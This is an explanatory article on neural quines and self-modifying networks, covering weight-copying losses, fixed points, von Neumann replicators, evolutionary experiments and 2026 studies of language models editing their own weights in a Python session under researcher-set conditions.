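# Neural networks that read, output or modify their own weights

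## What does it mean for a network to read, output or modify its own weights?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image, into another, such as a score for each object the image might show. The function it computes depends on adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. A training program sets the weights by making small corrections to them over many examples. After training, the weights of most networks stay fixed, and these networks neither receive their weights as input nor change them through their output.

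Researchers have lifted these restrictions in several ways. In the early 1990s they began designing networks that can read and change their own weights while running. Others have trained networks to output their own weights. Such a network is called a neural quine, after quines, which are programs that print their own source code. In 2026 researchers gave language models, the networks that generate text, a programming session in which to inspect and edit their own weights. They use much the same terms for these quite different experiments, and a result from one often reveals little about the others.

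### A network with four weights

Most networks consist of layers. A layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes each sum through a simple function. Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, write the operation of one layer as

$$y = \sigma(Wx + b)$$

where $x$ is the list of numbers coming in, $W$ a grid (a matrix) of weights, $b$ a list of constants called biases, and $\sigma$ the simple function, known as the activation function. Training sets the biases along with the entries of $W$, so biases count as weights here.

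With a single number per layer, the whole thing fits on two lines. Let the network take an input $x$, compute an intermediate or "hidden" value $h$, and return $y$:

$$h = \max(0,\; w_1 x + b_1)$$

$$y = w_2 h + b_2$$

The activation function in the first line replaces any negative number with zero; the second line has no activation function. Suppose the four weights are $w_1 = 2$, $b_1 = -1$, $w_2 = 3$ and $b_2 = 0.5$. For the input $x = 1$, the first layer gives $h = 1$ and the second gives $y = 3.5$. This calculation from input to output is called a forward pass. The values $h$ and $y$ are called activations. The network computes them again for each input, using the same four weights.

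Suppose the right answer for $x = 1$ was 2. Training measures the error with a loss, commonly the squared difference: $(3.5 - 2)^2 = 2.25$. Calculus gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight were increased slightly. The rates are 9 for $w_1$ and $b_1$, and 3 for $w_2$ and $b_2$, and together they form the gradient. Gradient descent multiplies each rate by a small number, called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the corresponding weight. With a learning rate of 0.01, $w_1$, $b_1$, $w_2$ and $b_2$ become 1.91, −1.09, 2.97 and 0.47. A second forward pass on the same input gives about 2.91, and the loss drops to 0.82. Training repeats this step over many examples, often millions of times.

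The network's two equations contain no loss and no gradient. A separate program computed the correction and wrote it into the weights, and deleting that program afterwards would not change what the network does. The same is true of larger networks, including Chang and Lipson's, which has 20,100 weights, and language models with billions.

### Using a weight and having its value

In the first forward pass above, the weight $w_1 = 2$ affected the results but did not appear in them. The second layer received only $h = 1$. It would have received the same value if $w_1$ had been 5 and $b_1$ had been −4, so on this input nothing later in the calculation can depend on which pair of values the network has. An experimenter could find $w_1$ and $b_1$ by running the network on $x = 1$ and $x = 2$, recording the hidden values 1 and 3, and solving the two resulting equations. But this requires a record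 of both runs and knowledge of the formula, and the four-weight network has neither.

Cognitive scientists debated a closely related point in the early 1990s. Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith held that what a trained network has learned is knowledge in the system but "not yet knowledge to the system", a phrase Dennett (1993) picks up in *Learning and Labeling*. Dennett compares it to a newly hatched cuckoo that pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The behaviour has a clear evolutionary rationale, but the chick doesn't understand it. Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, puts the contrast in terms closer to engineering. Some stored knowledge is declarative, meaning that separate processes can operate on it as data. A procedure merges knowledge with the process that uses it, so the only way to get at the knowledge is to run the procedure. Networks are an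 extreme case of this merging. Abrahamsen allows an exception when conditions let a separate process treat the procedure itself as data. A program that opens a file of weights is treating the network's procedure as data in this way.

These authors were thinking of what a network has learned about its subject, such as how to draw a person, and not of the numerical values of its weights. A network could output its weights, "2, −1, 3, 0.5", without carrying any information about what they do, for instance that they make the output 0.5 for every input below one half. It could also predict its own outputs accurately without representing the value of any of its weights.

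### Programs that print themselves

Computer programs face a puzzle of the same shape. A program that prints its own text seems to need a copy of that text inside it, but then the text includes the copy, which has to include another copy, and so on. A quine gets round this, and does so without reading its source code from a file. Chang and Lipson give an example in the programming language Python:

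```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s%%s)'
print(s%s)
```

The first line stores a text template for the whole program under the name `s`. The template has a gap, written `%r`, where its own text belongs. The second line fills the gap with the template and prints the result. Python puts the inserted text in quotation marks and leaves its `\n` and `%%` as written, which reproduces line one. Outside the gap, `\n` becomes a line break and `%%` becomes `%`, which reproduces line two.

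The program has two parts, data and code. The code prints the data and fills a gap in it with a copy of the same data. This avoids an infinite regress because the data doesn't need to contain a full copy of itself, only the gap. In mathematical terms, a quine is a fixed point, a value that a function maps to itself, where the function maps a program to what it prints.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved the recursion theorem in 1938. It guarantees that for any computable operation on program texts, some program performs that operation on its own text. The simplest example is a program that prints its own text. The theorem shows only that such programs exist in a general-purpose language. It gives no reason to expect that gradient descent will find such a construction in a network whose size and wiring are fixed in advance, or that a network containing one would use it.

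The comparison between programs and networks is still natural. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, call a network's weight matrix its program. On that view, a neural quine has to output its weights but does not have to output its wiring, much as the Python quine prints its two lines of text but not the interpreter that runs them.

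### Three abilities and three routes

A network reads a weight when the weight's value appears in its activations, where later steps can use it. It outputs a weight when it produces that value as its answer. It modifies a weight when its own calculation determines the weight's new value. This last definition excludes ordinary training, in which a separate program calculates the correction, and a user's instructions to a chatbot, which change its activations but not its weights.

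Having one of the three abilities does not imply having the others. A network could output the correct value of $w_1$ without having read it, if its calculation happened to produce that number. It could also add 0.1 to $w_1$ without access to the weight's previous value.

A network can gain each of these abilities in three ways. Its designer can build the ability into the architecture, the fixed wiring that exists before any training. Training can produce the ability in a network that has no special parts for it. Or a tool outside the network, such as a Python session, can fetch or replace the weights when the network outputs a command to do so.

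The clearest case of reading is a network in Schmidhuber's 1993 paper *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* that has the ability built in. The network runs in time steps, and each of its connections has a binary address. Some of its units output an address, and at the next step a special input unit takes on the current value of the weight at that address. For four weights, two such units are enough, since the addresses are 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the units output 10 and the weight there, $w_2$, is 3, the special input becomes 3. The connections added with these units have addresses too, so the network can read every weight. The wiring guarantees that the network can receive a weight's value as input, but not that it will learn to choose useful addresses. Schmidhuber presented the design as a thought experiment to show that such a network is possible, and reported no trained example.

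Chang and Lipson's neural quine is an example of a network trained to output its own weights. It receives the position of one of its weights and has to return the value at that position. No input unit supplies the value, so the network has to compute it, and gradient descent brings its answers closer to the true weights. But each correction also changes the weights, and so changes the correct answers. In the four-weight network, for example, the training step above changes the correct value of $w_2$ from 3 to 2.97.

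Irie and colleagues built a network that modifies its own weights. For each input, its weight matrix produces both an ordinary output and the values used to compute an update to that same matrix. The form of the update is part of the architecture, but gradient descent finds the matrix's starting values in advance, and these determine what updates it goes on to make. When such a network performs well, some of the credit therefore belongs to the designer's update rule and some to training.

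Outside tools can give a network all three abilities at once. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model a Python session holding a set of weights identical to its own. The session runs code that the model writes and returns the results as text. The code can print a weight, summarise a whole matrix or replace old values with new ones. This is a working example of Abrahamsen's exception, in which the network's procedure is data for a separate process. It is also the counterpart of a program opening its own source file, which the definition of a quine forbids. Printing weights this way is trivial, so the interesting question in such experiments is whether the model can find a change that helps.

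Systems differ in whether a model that edits "its own weights" changes the weights it is running on. In Fan and colleagues' sessions, the edits go to the other set of weights, which runs only when the model requests a test, and the weights of the model doing the editing never change. *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) uses a similar session, but if an edit improves the score on problems hidden from the model, the system merges it into the editing model's weights, and the altered model writes the next edit.

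Zhang and Li also distinguish a model that writes its weights from one that only influences them. They place SEAL, an earlier system, in the second group. In SEAL, a language model writes its own training examples and settings, and a round of gradient descent uses these to compute the weight changes. In Zhang and Li's own system, the model writes a program that constructs the weight change without using gradients.

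The distinction is real but less sharp than it may sound, because no language model picks millions of new weights one by one. A typical edit in Zhang and Li's set-up averages a layer's activations over problems the model got wrong and over problems it got right, takes the difference, and weakens the layer's output along that direction. The model chooses the layer, the comparison and the strength, and the new weights are calculated from the measured activations. The difference from SEAL lies in who chose the rule for turning measurements into weights. SEAL uses gradient descent, which people chose beforehand, whereas a self-editing model composes the rule during the session, though from a toolkit that people assembled and with a prompt that suggests the method described above.

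## Can a network output every one of its own weights?

A quine can keep printing until it has output its whole text, but a neural network returns a fixed number of values per forward pass, and it always has more weights than that. If the last layer takes $A$ inputs and returns $B$ outputs, its matrix has one weight for each pairing of an input with an output, or $AB$ in total, which is more than $B$ whenever $A$ exceeds 1. A layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs has 1,000 weights in its matrix, and each additional output adds another 100. If $A = 1$, the matrix has exactly $B$ weights, but no outputs are left for the layer's biases or for the weights of earlier layers.

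Real networks have far more weights than outputs. Chang and Lipson looked at DCGAN and DRAW, two publicly available programs that generate pictures of handwritten digits. DCGAN uses 12 million weights and DRAW uses 1 million to produce pictures of 784 pixels.

### One weight at a time

A network can avoid this obstacle by outputting one weight per forward pass, as Chang and Lipson's does. They took the idea from HyperNEAT, a method for evolving neural networks, which describes each connection by a coordinate and a weight. Their network takes a coordinate as input, and an outside program runs it on all 20,100 coordinates and collects the outputs.

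The simplest coordinate would be the weight's number in the list (1, 2, 3 and so on). Chang and Lipson rejected this because a network's output can change only so much when its input moves by 1. This limit, called a Lipschitz bound, depends on the network's weights. If it is 0.05 and the network correctly outputs 0.2 for weight 7, its output for weight 8 can't be lower than 0.15, even if the true value is −0.2. Neighbouring weights often differ by that much. Larger weights would let the output change more, but the network would then have to output those larger weights too.

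A one-hot coordinate avoids the problem. It is a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the weight. In the four-weight network, $w_2$ comes third, so its coordinate is (0, 0, 1, 0). Any two such coordinates are equally far apart, so no weight has neighbours whose values it must resemble.

The drawback is that the size obstacle returns at the input. The coordinate list needs an entry for each of the 20,100 weights, so connecting it to a first hidden layer of 100 units takes a matrix with 2,010,000 entries. If those entries also counted as weights to be copied, the list would need more than two million entries, and the matrix would grow a hundredfold. No network size works, because a network with $N$ weights would need at least $100N$ weights in this matrix alone.

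Chang and Lipson therefore fill this matrix with random numbers at the start, never train it, and leave it out of the copying. They call it a fixed random projection. Multiplying it by a one-hot coordinate picks out one column, so each weight in effect has a permanent label of 100 random numbers, which the trained layers learn to turn into the weight's value. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so the labels of different weights stay well apart.

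A fixed random layer can also go at the output end. In *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (2025), Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues wanted a network to generate changes to all of its own adjustable weights, one block at a time. The adjustable layers compute a short list of numbers, and a fixed random layer expands it to the size of a block. Since nothing has to generate the fixed layer, it can be as large as necessary. However, this design limits the range of outputs. For example, a fixed matrix that expands 32 numbers into 1,000 can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible lists of 1,000 numbers. That is tolerable for producing random variation in an evolving population, which was the paper's aim, but it would be a serious handicap in making an exact copy.

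*Constructing Organism Networks from Collaborative Self-Replicators* (Illium, Zorn and colleagues, 2022) uses no large fixed layer. Its network receives four numbers: a weight's current value, its layer, the unit it leads into, and its place among that unit's weights. Four inputs need only a small first layer, so the network can copy every weight. But the first input is already the value the network must output, so a network that passes it straight through copies its own weights perfectly, and would copy any other network's weights just as well. Such a network is like a program that receives its own source code as input, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a quine.

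### A quine with two weights

A network can output all its weights, one at a time, if it takes each weight's coordinates as input. This doesn't guarantee that all the outputs can be correct, because the network computes them using the same weights they have to match.

Write $\theta$ for the list of weights to be copied and $f_\theta(c)$ for the network's output at coordinate $c$. Collecting the outputs for all coordinates gives a new list, $F(\theta)$, as long as the old one. A perfect neural quine is a solution of

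$$F(\theta) = \theta$$

so its weights are a fixed point of $F$. The loss that Chang and Lipson train on adds up the squared differences between the two sides, and it is zero exactly when the equation holds.

There is usually one trivial solution, called the zero quine. If every weight is zero and the activation functions turn zero into zero, every output is also zero. Chang and Lipson mention its counterpart among programs, the empty text, which most compilers turn into an empty text. The interesting question is whether other solutions exist.

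A network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, and no activation function is small enough to solve by hand:

$$f(c) = a x_c + b$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the fixed labels of the two weights and play the part of the random projection. Output 1 must equal $a$ and output 2 must equal $b$:

$$a x_1 + b = a, \qquad a x_2 + b = b$$

The second equation reduces to $a x_2 = 0$. If $x_2$ is not zero, $a$ must be zero, and the first equation then makes $b$ zero too, so only the zero quine exists. If $x_2 = 0$, the second equation holds for any weights, and the first requires $b = a(1 - x_1)$. With $x_1 = 0.5$, the weights $a = 2$ and $b = 1$ are an exact non-zero quine, because output 1 is $2 \times 0.5 + 1 = 2$ and output 2 is $2 \times 0 + 1 = 1$. Any other non-zero pair in which $a$ is twice $b$ also works.

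Which case applies depends only on the labels, which training doesn't change. A random draw would practically never make $x_2$ exactly zero, so a network this simple almost always has only the zero quine.

Even if we know a solution exists, we also need a way to reach it. An obvious method is regeneration, which repeatedly replaces the weights with the network's own predictions of them. The table shows regeneration starting from $a = 0$, $b = 1$, with $x_1$ fixed at 0.5 and three choices of $x_2$.

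| Round | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = -0.1$ | $x_2 = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1.5, 1 | 1.5, 0.9 | 1.5, 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.75, 1 | 1.65, 0.75 | 1.85, 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.998, 1 | 0.23, −0.01 | 5.16, 3.37 |
| 20 | 2.000, 1 | −0.03, −0.01 | 21.4, 14.0 |

With $x_2 = 0$, the weight $b$ never changes and the distance between $a$ and 2 halves every round, so the network converges to the exact quine. With $x_2 = -0.1$, the weights first grow and then shrink to zero. With $x_2 = 0.1$, they grow by about 15 per cent a round indefinitely. The three runs look similar for the first few rounds.

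### What changes in larger networks

In a network with several layers, weights multiply one another, and this alone can create solutions that the earlier two-weight network lacks. For example, a network with two layers, one weight each and no biases computes $f(c) = abx_c$. The conditions are then $a = abx_1$ and $b = abx_2$. If neither weight is zero, dividing the first equation by $a$ and the second by $b$ gives $b = 1/x_1$ and $a = 1/x_2$. For the labels 0.5 and −0.1, which left the earlier network with only the zero quine, the nonzero quine is $a = -10$, $b = 2$.

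Regeneration won't find this quine, though, because it is an equilibrium from which any disturbance grows. If $a$ starts 1 per cent too large, both weights are 1 per cent too large after one round, 2 per cent after two and 4 per cent after three. After ten rounds they are about 163 times their proper size. If $a$ starts 1 per cent too small, both weights shrink towards zero, and after ten rounds they are at about 0.6 per cent of their proper size.

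Activation functions can help with both existence and stability. Put the original two-weight network through the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

$$f(c) = \sigma(a x_c + b)$$

With the labels 0.5 and −0.1 again, this network has an exact quine at roughly $a = 0.732$ and $b = 0.637$. Regeneration converges to it from any starting weights, because each round brings any two sets of weights closer together.

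A non-zero perfect quine at least exists for every network that ends in the logistic function and has continuous activation functions throughout, whatever its size or labels. If all the weights lie between 0 and 1, so do all the outputs, and the outputs vary continuously with the weights. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard result in topology, some set of weights in this range must then be a fixed point, meaning that the network outputs exactly those weights. The fixed point can't be zero because the logistic function never returns zero.

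The theorem is of limited use because it gives no method for finding the solution, and regeneration is not guaranteed to lead to it in a large network. In the two-weight example, the labels allow only one quine, so its weights cannot be chosen to suit another task.

The theorem is even less useful for Chang and Lipson's own network, because its activation function, SeLU, turns zero into zero. The zero quine therefore exists, and they give no proof that a non-zero perfect quine does. When they applied regeneration without training in between, the weights rapidly went to zero.

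The value-fed networks of Illium and colleagues have exact non-zero solutions. Their basic version has no activation functions, so one solution is to set the weights along one path from the value input to the output to 1 and all other weights to 0. If errors in those weights multiply the value by 1.01 instead of 1, one round of copying enlarges every weight on the path by 1 per cent, which raises the multiplier further. If the multiplier starts below 1, the same process shrinks the weights. This fits Illium and colleagues' report that the weights of randomly initialised networks either vanish or grow without limit when the networks repeatedly overwrite themselves. Zorn, Altmann and colleagues, in *Self-Adaptive Robustness of Applied Neural-Network-Soups*, likewise note that fixed points exist in theory but that this process alone yields no stable, non-trivial ones. Training the networks gives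 better results than repeated overwriting.

Because computers round numbers, researchers usually accept an approximate solution. Illium and colleagues call a network an ε-fixpoint if every weight it outputs is within ε of the true one. This definition is sensible but needs care near zero, because a network whose weights and outputs are all smaller than ε/2 in magnitude meets the definition even if its errors are large relative to its weights.

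### Von Neumann's components

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build a copy of itself. His answer appeared in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which Arthur Burks edited and completed. In his design, the machine stores a description of itself and uses it twice. A constructor follows the description to build the offspring, and a copier duplicates the description without interpreting it, so that the offspring has one too. The Python quine uses its template in the same two ways.

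According to Chang and Lipson's summary, a non-trivial self-replicator needs three components, none of which can replicate by itself: a description of the replicator, a mechanism that copies descriptions, and a mechanism that embeds the copier in the replicator.

A hand-built neural network can satisfy von Neumann's design exactly, as Norton (2026) showed in *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks*. The units output 0 or 1, the weights are −1, 0 or 1, and the biases are whole numbers. One network, with fixed weights, runs other networks. Its activations store a second network as a list of records. Each record gives one unit's two weights, its bias, and the addresses the unit reads from and writes to. The first network runs one record per step.

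Norton's smallest self-replicator is a stored network of 143 records. It reads its description twice, first to build a new network in the next block of memory and then to copy the description, before handing over control. The new network and every later generation have exactly the same weights and biases as the original. Copying errors do not build up, because the sums inside the units are whole numbers and a disturbance of less than one half leaves a unit's output unchanged. Norton proved all this in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

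A larger construction in the same work, a general-purpose computer made of 17,598 units, comes closer to what a neural quine is supposed to do. It has 51,132 non-zero weights and one bias per unit. Started with a compressed description on an input tape, it outputs all of these weights and biases, then the contents of its memory and its tape. The output is 305,508 bytes long and takes about 1.66 million steps. Spreading the output over time avoids the size obstacle, and no part of the network has to be exempted, as Chang and Lipson's projection was. So a network can output every one of its weights exactly. However, Norton designed this one by hand rather than training it by gradient descent, and supplied the description from outside the weights.

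Chang and Lipson match von Neumann's components to parts of their own network: the coordinates are the description, the function that the network computes is the copier, and the random projection is the embedding mechanism. The match is loose. A description in von Neumann's sense would allow a separate constructor to build the machine, but these coordinates identify only the positions of the weights, not their values, and the same 20,100 coordinates would work for any network of that shape. An outside program also has to install the copied weights in a new network, because the projection does not.

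### Do the missing parts matter?

In *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, Schmidgall (2021) objects that it is hard to argue that neural quines truly replicate themselves, because they depend on machinery for training and copying that they do not produce. Schmidgall instead trained a network to output, character by character, the text of the program that builds and trains it. When the output is correct, the program saves it as a new file and runs it, and the new program trains its own network.

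This includes the training procedure in the copy but not the weights, since each new network starts from random ones. The program also relies on things outside the copy, including an interpreter to run it and a stored version of its own source code, which it compares with the network's output during training.

Every known replicator depends on something it doesn't copy. The Python quine does not print the Python interpreter. Von Neumann's machine ran in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule, and it did not reproduce the rule. Norton's stored networks do not reproduce the network that runs them. Requiring a replicator to copy everything it depends on would disqualify all of these, so that can't be the right test.

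However, some dependence is clearly too much. The lecture slides *von Neumann and Complexity* quote a 1970 example from Burks, in which a grid's rule switches a cell on whenever a neighbour is on. A single "on" cell then "reproduces" across the grid, but the rule does all the copying. Burks proposed to exclude such cases by requiring a self-reproducing automaton to also be a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

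The ability to construct any machine is a high bar for a quine, and one comment printed in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls it "absurdly overkill" if self-replication is the only goal. According to the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann regarded replication alone as trivial, something that crystals achieve, and wanted to know what machines need in order to evolve greater complexity. The book chapter *From Idea to Reality* explains that he also wanted them to perform arbitrary useful tasks besides reproducing. A network that lacks his components may not achieve those aims but could still output its own weights.

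Burks's example suggests a more modest test, which is where the copied values come from. In the value-fed scheme, an outside program supplies each value and the network may simply pass it on. In Chang and Lipson's scheme, the values have to come from the trained weights. The projection has about a hundred times as many entries as there are copied weights, but its entries were fixed before training began, so they can't contain the values that training later produced. They also hold little information, since a few lines of code and the seed of a random number generator can recreate them all.

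The copied weights depend on the projection. In the two-weight network, $a = 2$ and $b = 1$ form a quine when $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0$. Changing $x_1$ to 0.3 makes output 1 equal 1.6, which no longer matches $a$. A neural quine is therefore a quine only for a particular projection, but it can still be called a quine, just as the Python program can even though it is a quine only in Python. Schmidgall's objection does count against calling it a self-replicator, because a separate program has to query the network 20,100 times and put the outputs into a new network.

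## How well do trained neural quines copy themselves?

Training produces approximate quines, and it is easy to misjudge how good the approximation is. Chang and Lipson made the first published attempt in 2018 with a network of 20,100 weights. A fixed random projection feeds into two trained layers of 100 units each, followed by a single output unit. The trained layers evidently have no biases, because two 100-by-100 matrices and 100 output weights account for all 20,100.

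The training loss, which Chang and Lipson call the self-replicating loss, is the sum of the squared copying errors. Each correction changes the weights, and therefore the values the network should output. Updating these target values after every correction would be slow, so Chang and Lipson updated them only at the start of each epoch, which is one pass through all the coordinates. An epoch consisted of 2,010 corrections, each based on ten coordinates.

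Chang and Lipson tried six variants of gradient descent. Adamax, which adapts the step size for each weight, worked best, reducing the loss from 90.16 to 32.10 in 100 epochs. With Adagrad the loss rose, and with RMSprop it exploded from the start. They also tried hill-climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the change if the loss falls. Hill-climbing took about 5,000 epochs to match ten epochs of plain gradient descent, and it could not significantly improve the Adamax result. This suggests that Adamax had reached a local optimum, where small changes in the weights no longer help.

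The best result in "Neural Network Quine" was a loss of 0.86, reached after ten cycles of one epoch of Adamax followed by one round of regeneration. Dividing that loss by the network's 20,100 weights and taking the square root gives a typical error of about 0.0065 per weight.

| Stage | Loss | Typical error per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.16 | 0.067 |
| 100 epochs of Adamax | 32.10 | 0.040 |
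| Ten cycles of Adamax and regeneration | 0.86 | 0.0065 |

These figures are root-mean-square errors, although Chang and Lipson describe them as average absolute differences. Root-mean-square error gives more weight to large errors, so the average absolute differences were probably somewhat smaller.

### Small errors and small weights

The table alone doesn't show how good the copies were, because an error of 0.0065 is very small for weights of around 1 but as large as the weights themselves if they are around 0.0065. The loss before training gives a rough upper limit on the size of the starting weights. An untrained network's outputs are almost unrelated to its weights, so the loss is roughly the sum of the squared weights plus the sum of the squared outputs. The squared weights therefore added up to about 90 at most, which means a typical starting weight was no larger than about 0.067.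 A network that output zero for every coordinate would have had a loss at least as low as the untrained network's.

The all-zero answer makes a useful baseline. Dividing the loss by the sum of the squared weights gives a relative error:

$$R = \frac{\sum_c \left(f_\theta(c) - \theta_c\right)^2}{\sum_c \theta_c^2}$$

A perfect non-zero quine has $R = 0$, and a network that outputs zero for every weight has $R = 1$. Suppose three weights are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, and the network outputs half of each. The loss is 0.035 and $R$ is 0.25. If all the weights and outputs shrink to a tenth, the loss drops to 0.00035, but $R$ is still 0.25 because each output is still half its weight.

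Shrinkage on this scale could explain the whole improvement in the table. If the weights and outputs of Chang and Lipson's network had both shrunk to a tenth of their starting size, the loss would have dropped from 90.16 to 0.90 without the network getting any better at copying itself.

Chang and Lipson inspected the regenerated weights and reported that their order of magnitude was in line with a normal network's, so the solution appeared to be non-trivial. This rules out a collapse to zero, but not a moderate shrinkage. If the weights kept their starting size, the typical error was at least 10 per cent of a typical weight, which could still be a fairly good copy, but if they shrank threefold, it was at least 30 per cent. The result without regeneration is weaker, since a loss of 32.10 means that $R$ was at least 0.36 with weights of the starting size.

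Another helpful baseline would be to compare the network's outputs with its weights in shuffled order. If the loss were nearly as low as with the correct order, the network would have learned the general range of its weights but not which value belongs where.

Chang and Lipson also reported the self-replicating quotient, a measure Adams and Lipson proposed in 2009. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely an accurate copy is to arise through the replicator's own mechanism than by chance. They calculated 6.44 for the Adamax network and 10.06 for the regenerated one. For comparison, they cited estimates of less than 0.69 for Penrose's self-replicating tiles and at least 46.05 for animals.

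However, both of the network's scores equal the natural logarithm of 20,100 divided by the loss, so they add no information beyond the loss and share its weakness. By this formula, the untrained network already scores 5.41, far above the tiles, and a zero quine scores infinity.

### Why regeneration needs training in between

Regeneration on its own took the weights to zero so fast because the network has three layers of weights. For small values, the activation function is roughly proportional to its input on either side of zero, so halving all the weights halves the signal once in each layer and divides the output by about eight.

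Suppose the outputs are typically half as large as the weights. One regeneration halves the weights. The new outputs are about an eighth as large as the new weights, so the second regeneration shrinks the weights eightfold, and the third by a factor of about 500. The real process also scrambles the pattern of the weights, but the shrinkage compounds in much the same way.

An epoch of Adamax between regenerations counteracts this by moving the outputs towards the weights at their current size. Once the two are about equally large, regeneration barely changes the overall scale. Regeneration may also make the next round of training easier, because a network of this shape has just produced the new weights. The starting weights were random numbers with no pattern to learn. Chang and Lipson did not test this explanation, but they found that regeneration was sensitive to the choice of starting weights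 and activation function. It also takes a lot of computation, since each regeneration requires 20,100 forward passes.

### Copying and reading digits

Training a network to classify images as well as copy itself can help keep its weights away from zero, because a network with all-zero weights gives the same answer for every image. Chang and Lipson trained a version of their quine that also classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. The coordinate fed 50 of the first 100 units and the image fed the other 50. Ten extra outputs, one per digit, raised the number of weights to 21,100. The training loss was the copying loss plus 0.01 times the classification loss.

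After 30 epochs the quine classified 90.41 per cent of the test images correctly. An identical network trained only on digits reached 96.33 per cent. The quine misclassified 959 images and the other network 367, though Chang and Lipson call the two comparable.

Meanwhile, its copying got worse. Both losses fell in the first few epochs, but then the copying loss rose enough to push up the combined loss. In longer runs, the classification loss settled while the copying loss exploded. The 90.41 per cent figure therefore comes from a network that was already losing its ability to copy itself.

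Training on the sum of two losses increased the sum, which is odd. Chang and Lipson say that training prioritised the digit task. A more specific explanation may be that the targets are updated only once per epoch. Suppose a weight is 1 and the network's output for it is 0.8, a squared error of 0.04. During the next epoch the digit task pushes the weight up to 1.5, and the output rises to 0.9. The error against the old target of 1 has fallen to 0.01, so training appears to be working, but the error against the actual weight has risen to 0.36. Gradient descent with fixed targets can't account for this increase, because it treats the targets as constants. Training on digits often enlarges weights, since larger weights make a classifier's answers more confident.

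Chang and Lipson conclude from the lower accuracy that copying takes up a significant part of the network's capacity. But the network may have had room for both tasks, and the copying loss may have moved the weights toward values that were worse for reading digits. Repeating the experiment with wider layers would help separate the two explanations, since extra capacity should narrow the accuracy gap only if capacity was the problem.

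### The comparison with animals

In Chang and Lipson's network, the digit task took priority over self-copying. They compare this to the trade-off between survival and reproduction in animals, and suggest that survival usually takes priority when the two conflict. Starving animals, for example, usually produce less sex hormone, which favours survival. The male dark fishing spider is an exception, because mating immobilises it and the female may then eat it.

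The comparison leaves out selection. An animal that survives but never reproduces leaves no descendants, which limits how far evolution can favour survival over reproduction. In the digit experiment, nothing happened to a network that copied itself badly. There was one network, the experimenters set the balance between its tasks, and no later network inherited anything from it.

In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, Shvartzman and Ram (2024) studied a similar pair of tasks and added selection. Their networks copy a 100-bit "genotype" instead of their weights. The genotype encodes the network's layers and training settings, and a separate network, trained beforehand and then kept fixed, decodes it into program text. Every new network starts from random weights and trains to classify MNIST digits and to reproduce any genotype it receives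 as input. It then copies its own genotype. Networks that classify better have more offspring, and copying errors serve as mutations. If a mutation makes the program text invalid, the offspring dies.

The genotype includes the balance between copying and classification during training, so this balance could evolve. Over 6,000 generations of 1,000 networks, copying errors fell from between 2 and 7 per copy in the first 15 generations to an average of 0.04 in the last 500. Several mutations that spread through the population reduced copying errors by 1.8 to 13 per cent but also reduced classification accuracy by 0.01 to 0.07 per cent.

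Copying and classification therefore traded off, as expected from Chang and Lipson's comparison. The clearest case was a mutation in generation 805 that moved one layer from copying to classification. Accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.96, while copying errors rose from under 0.02 to 5.5 per copy. But the overall trend was the reverse of theirs. Copying did not give way to classification when bad copying affected descendants. The drift in their 2018 experiment therefore looks like a product of its training procedure, not a general tendency of replicators.

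Both experiments show that the tasks interfere with each other inside the network. When Shvartzman and Ram replaced the digit images with random ones, copying errors increased 2.3-fold, although the genotypes were the same. In Chang and Lipson's digit network, the predicted weights also depend on the image that accompanies the coordinate. This prevented them from using regeneration, because each prediction needs an image as input and random images did not work well.

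### Networks that receive the weight they copy

A group in Munich achieved the smallest copying errors with the value-fed scheme, in which the network receives a weight's current value along with its position. Gabor, Illium and colleagues (2022) compared several types of network and found that ordinary gradient training readily produces non-trivial replicators. Illium and colleagues trained each network to return the weights it receives and reported a remaining error of $10^{-7}$ or less, about 65,000 times smaller than Chang and Lipson's 0.0065.

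The two numbers are not comparable, because a value-fed network can copy perfectly by passing its input straight through. Its baseline should therefore be an error of zero. An error of $10^{-7}$ is about what rounding in 32-bit arithmetic produces for values near 1, so training found something very close to pass-through. That is much easier than producing 20,100 values from their positions.

It is more informative to ask how long the copying lasts when the network repeatedly overwrites its own weights. Take a network with three layers of weights and no activation functions, and suppose it multiplies each value by $1 + \delta$ instead of 1. Overwriting enlarges the weights in all three layers by that factor, so the new multiplier is

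$$(1+\delta)(1+\delta)^3 = (1+\delta)^4 \approx 1 + 4\delta$$

The error quadruples in every round. Starting from $10^{-7}$, it passes $10^{-5}$ after four rounds and is as large as the weights after about twelve. This simple calculation ignores the position inputs, but it shows why a network that copies itself once with a tiny error may not keep copying itself accurately over many rounds.

Illium and colleagues measured durability by adding random noise and counting how many rounds of overwriting the networks survived with errors below $10^{-5}$. Networks that had also learned to help add two numbers lasted longer on average than those in the group's earlier studies, some of which the researchers had built by hand to copy themselves perfectly. The results varied widely between networks. Networks that had learned to help classify digits were about as durable as the earlier ones.

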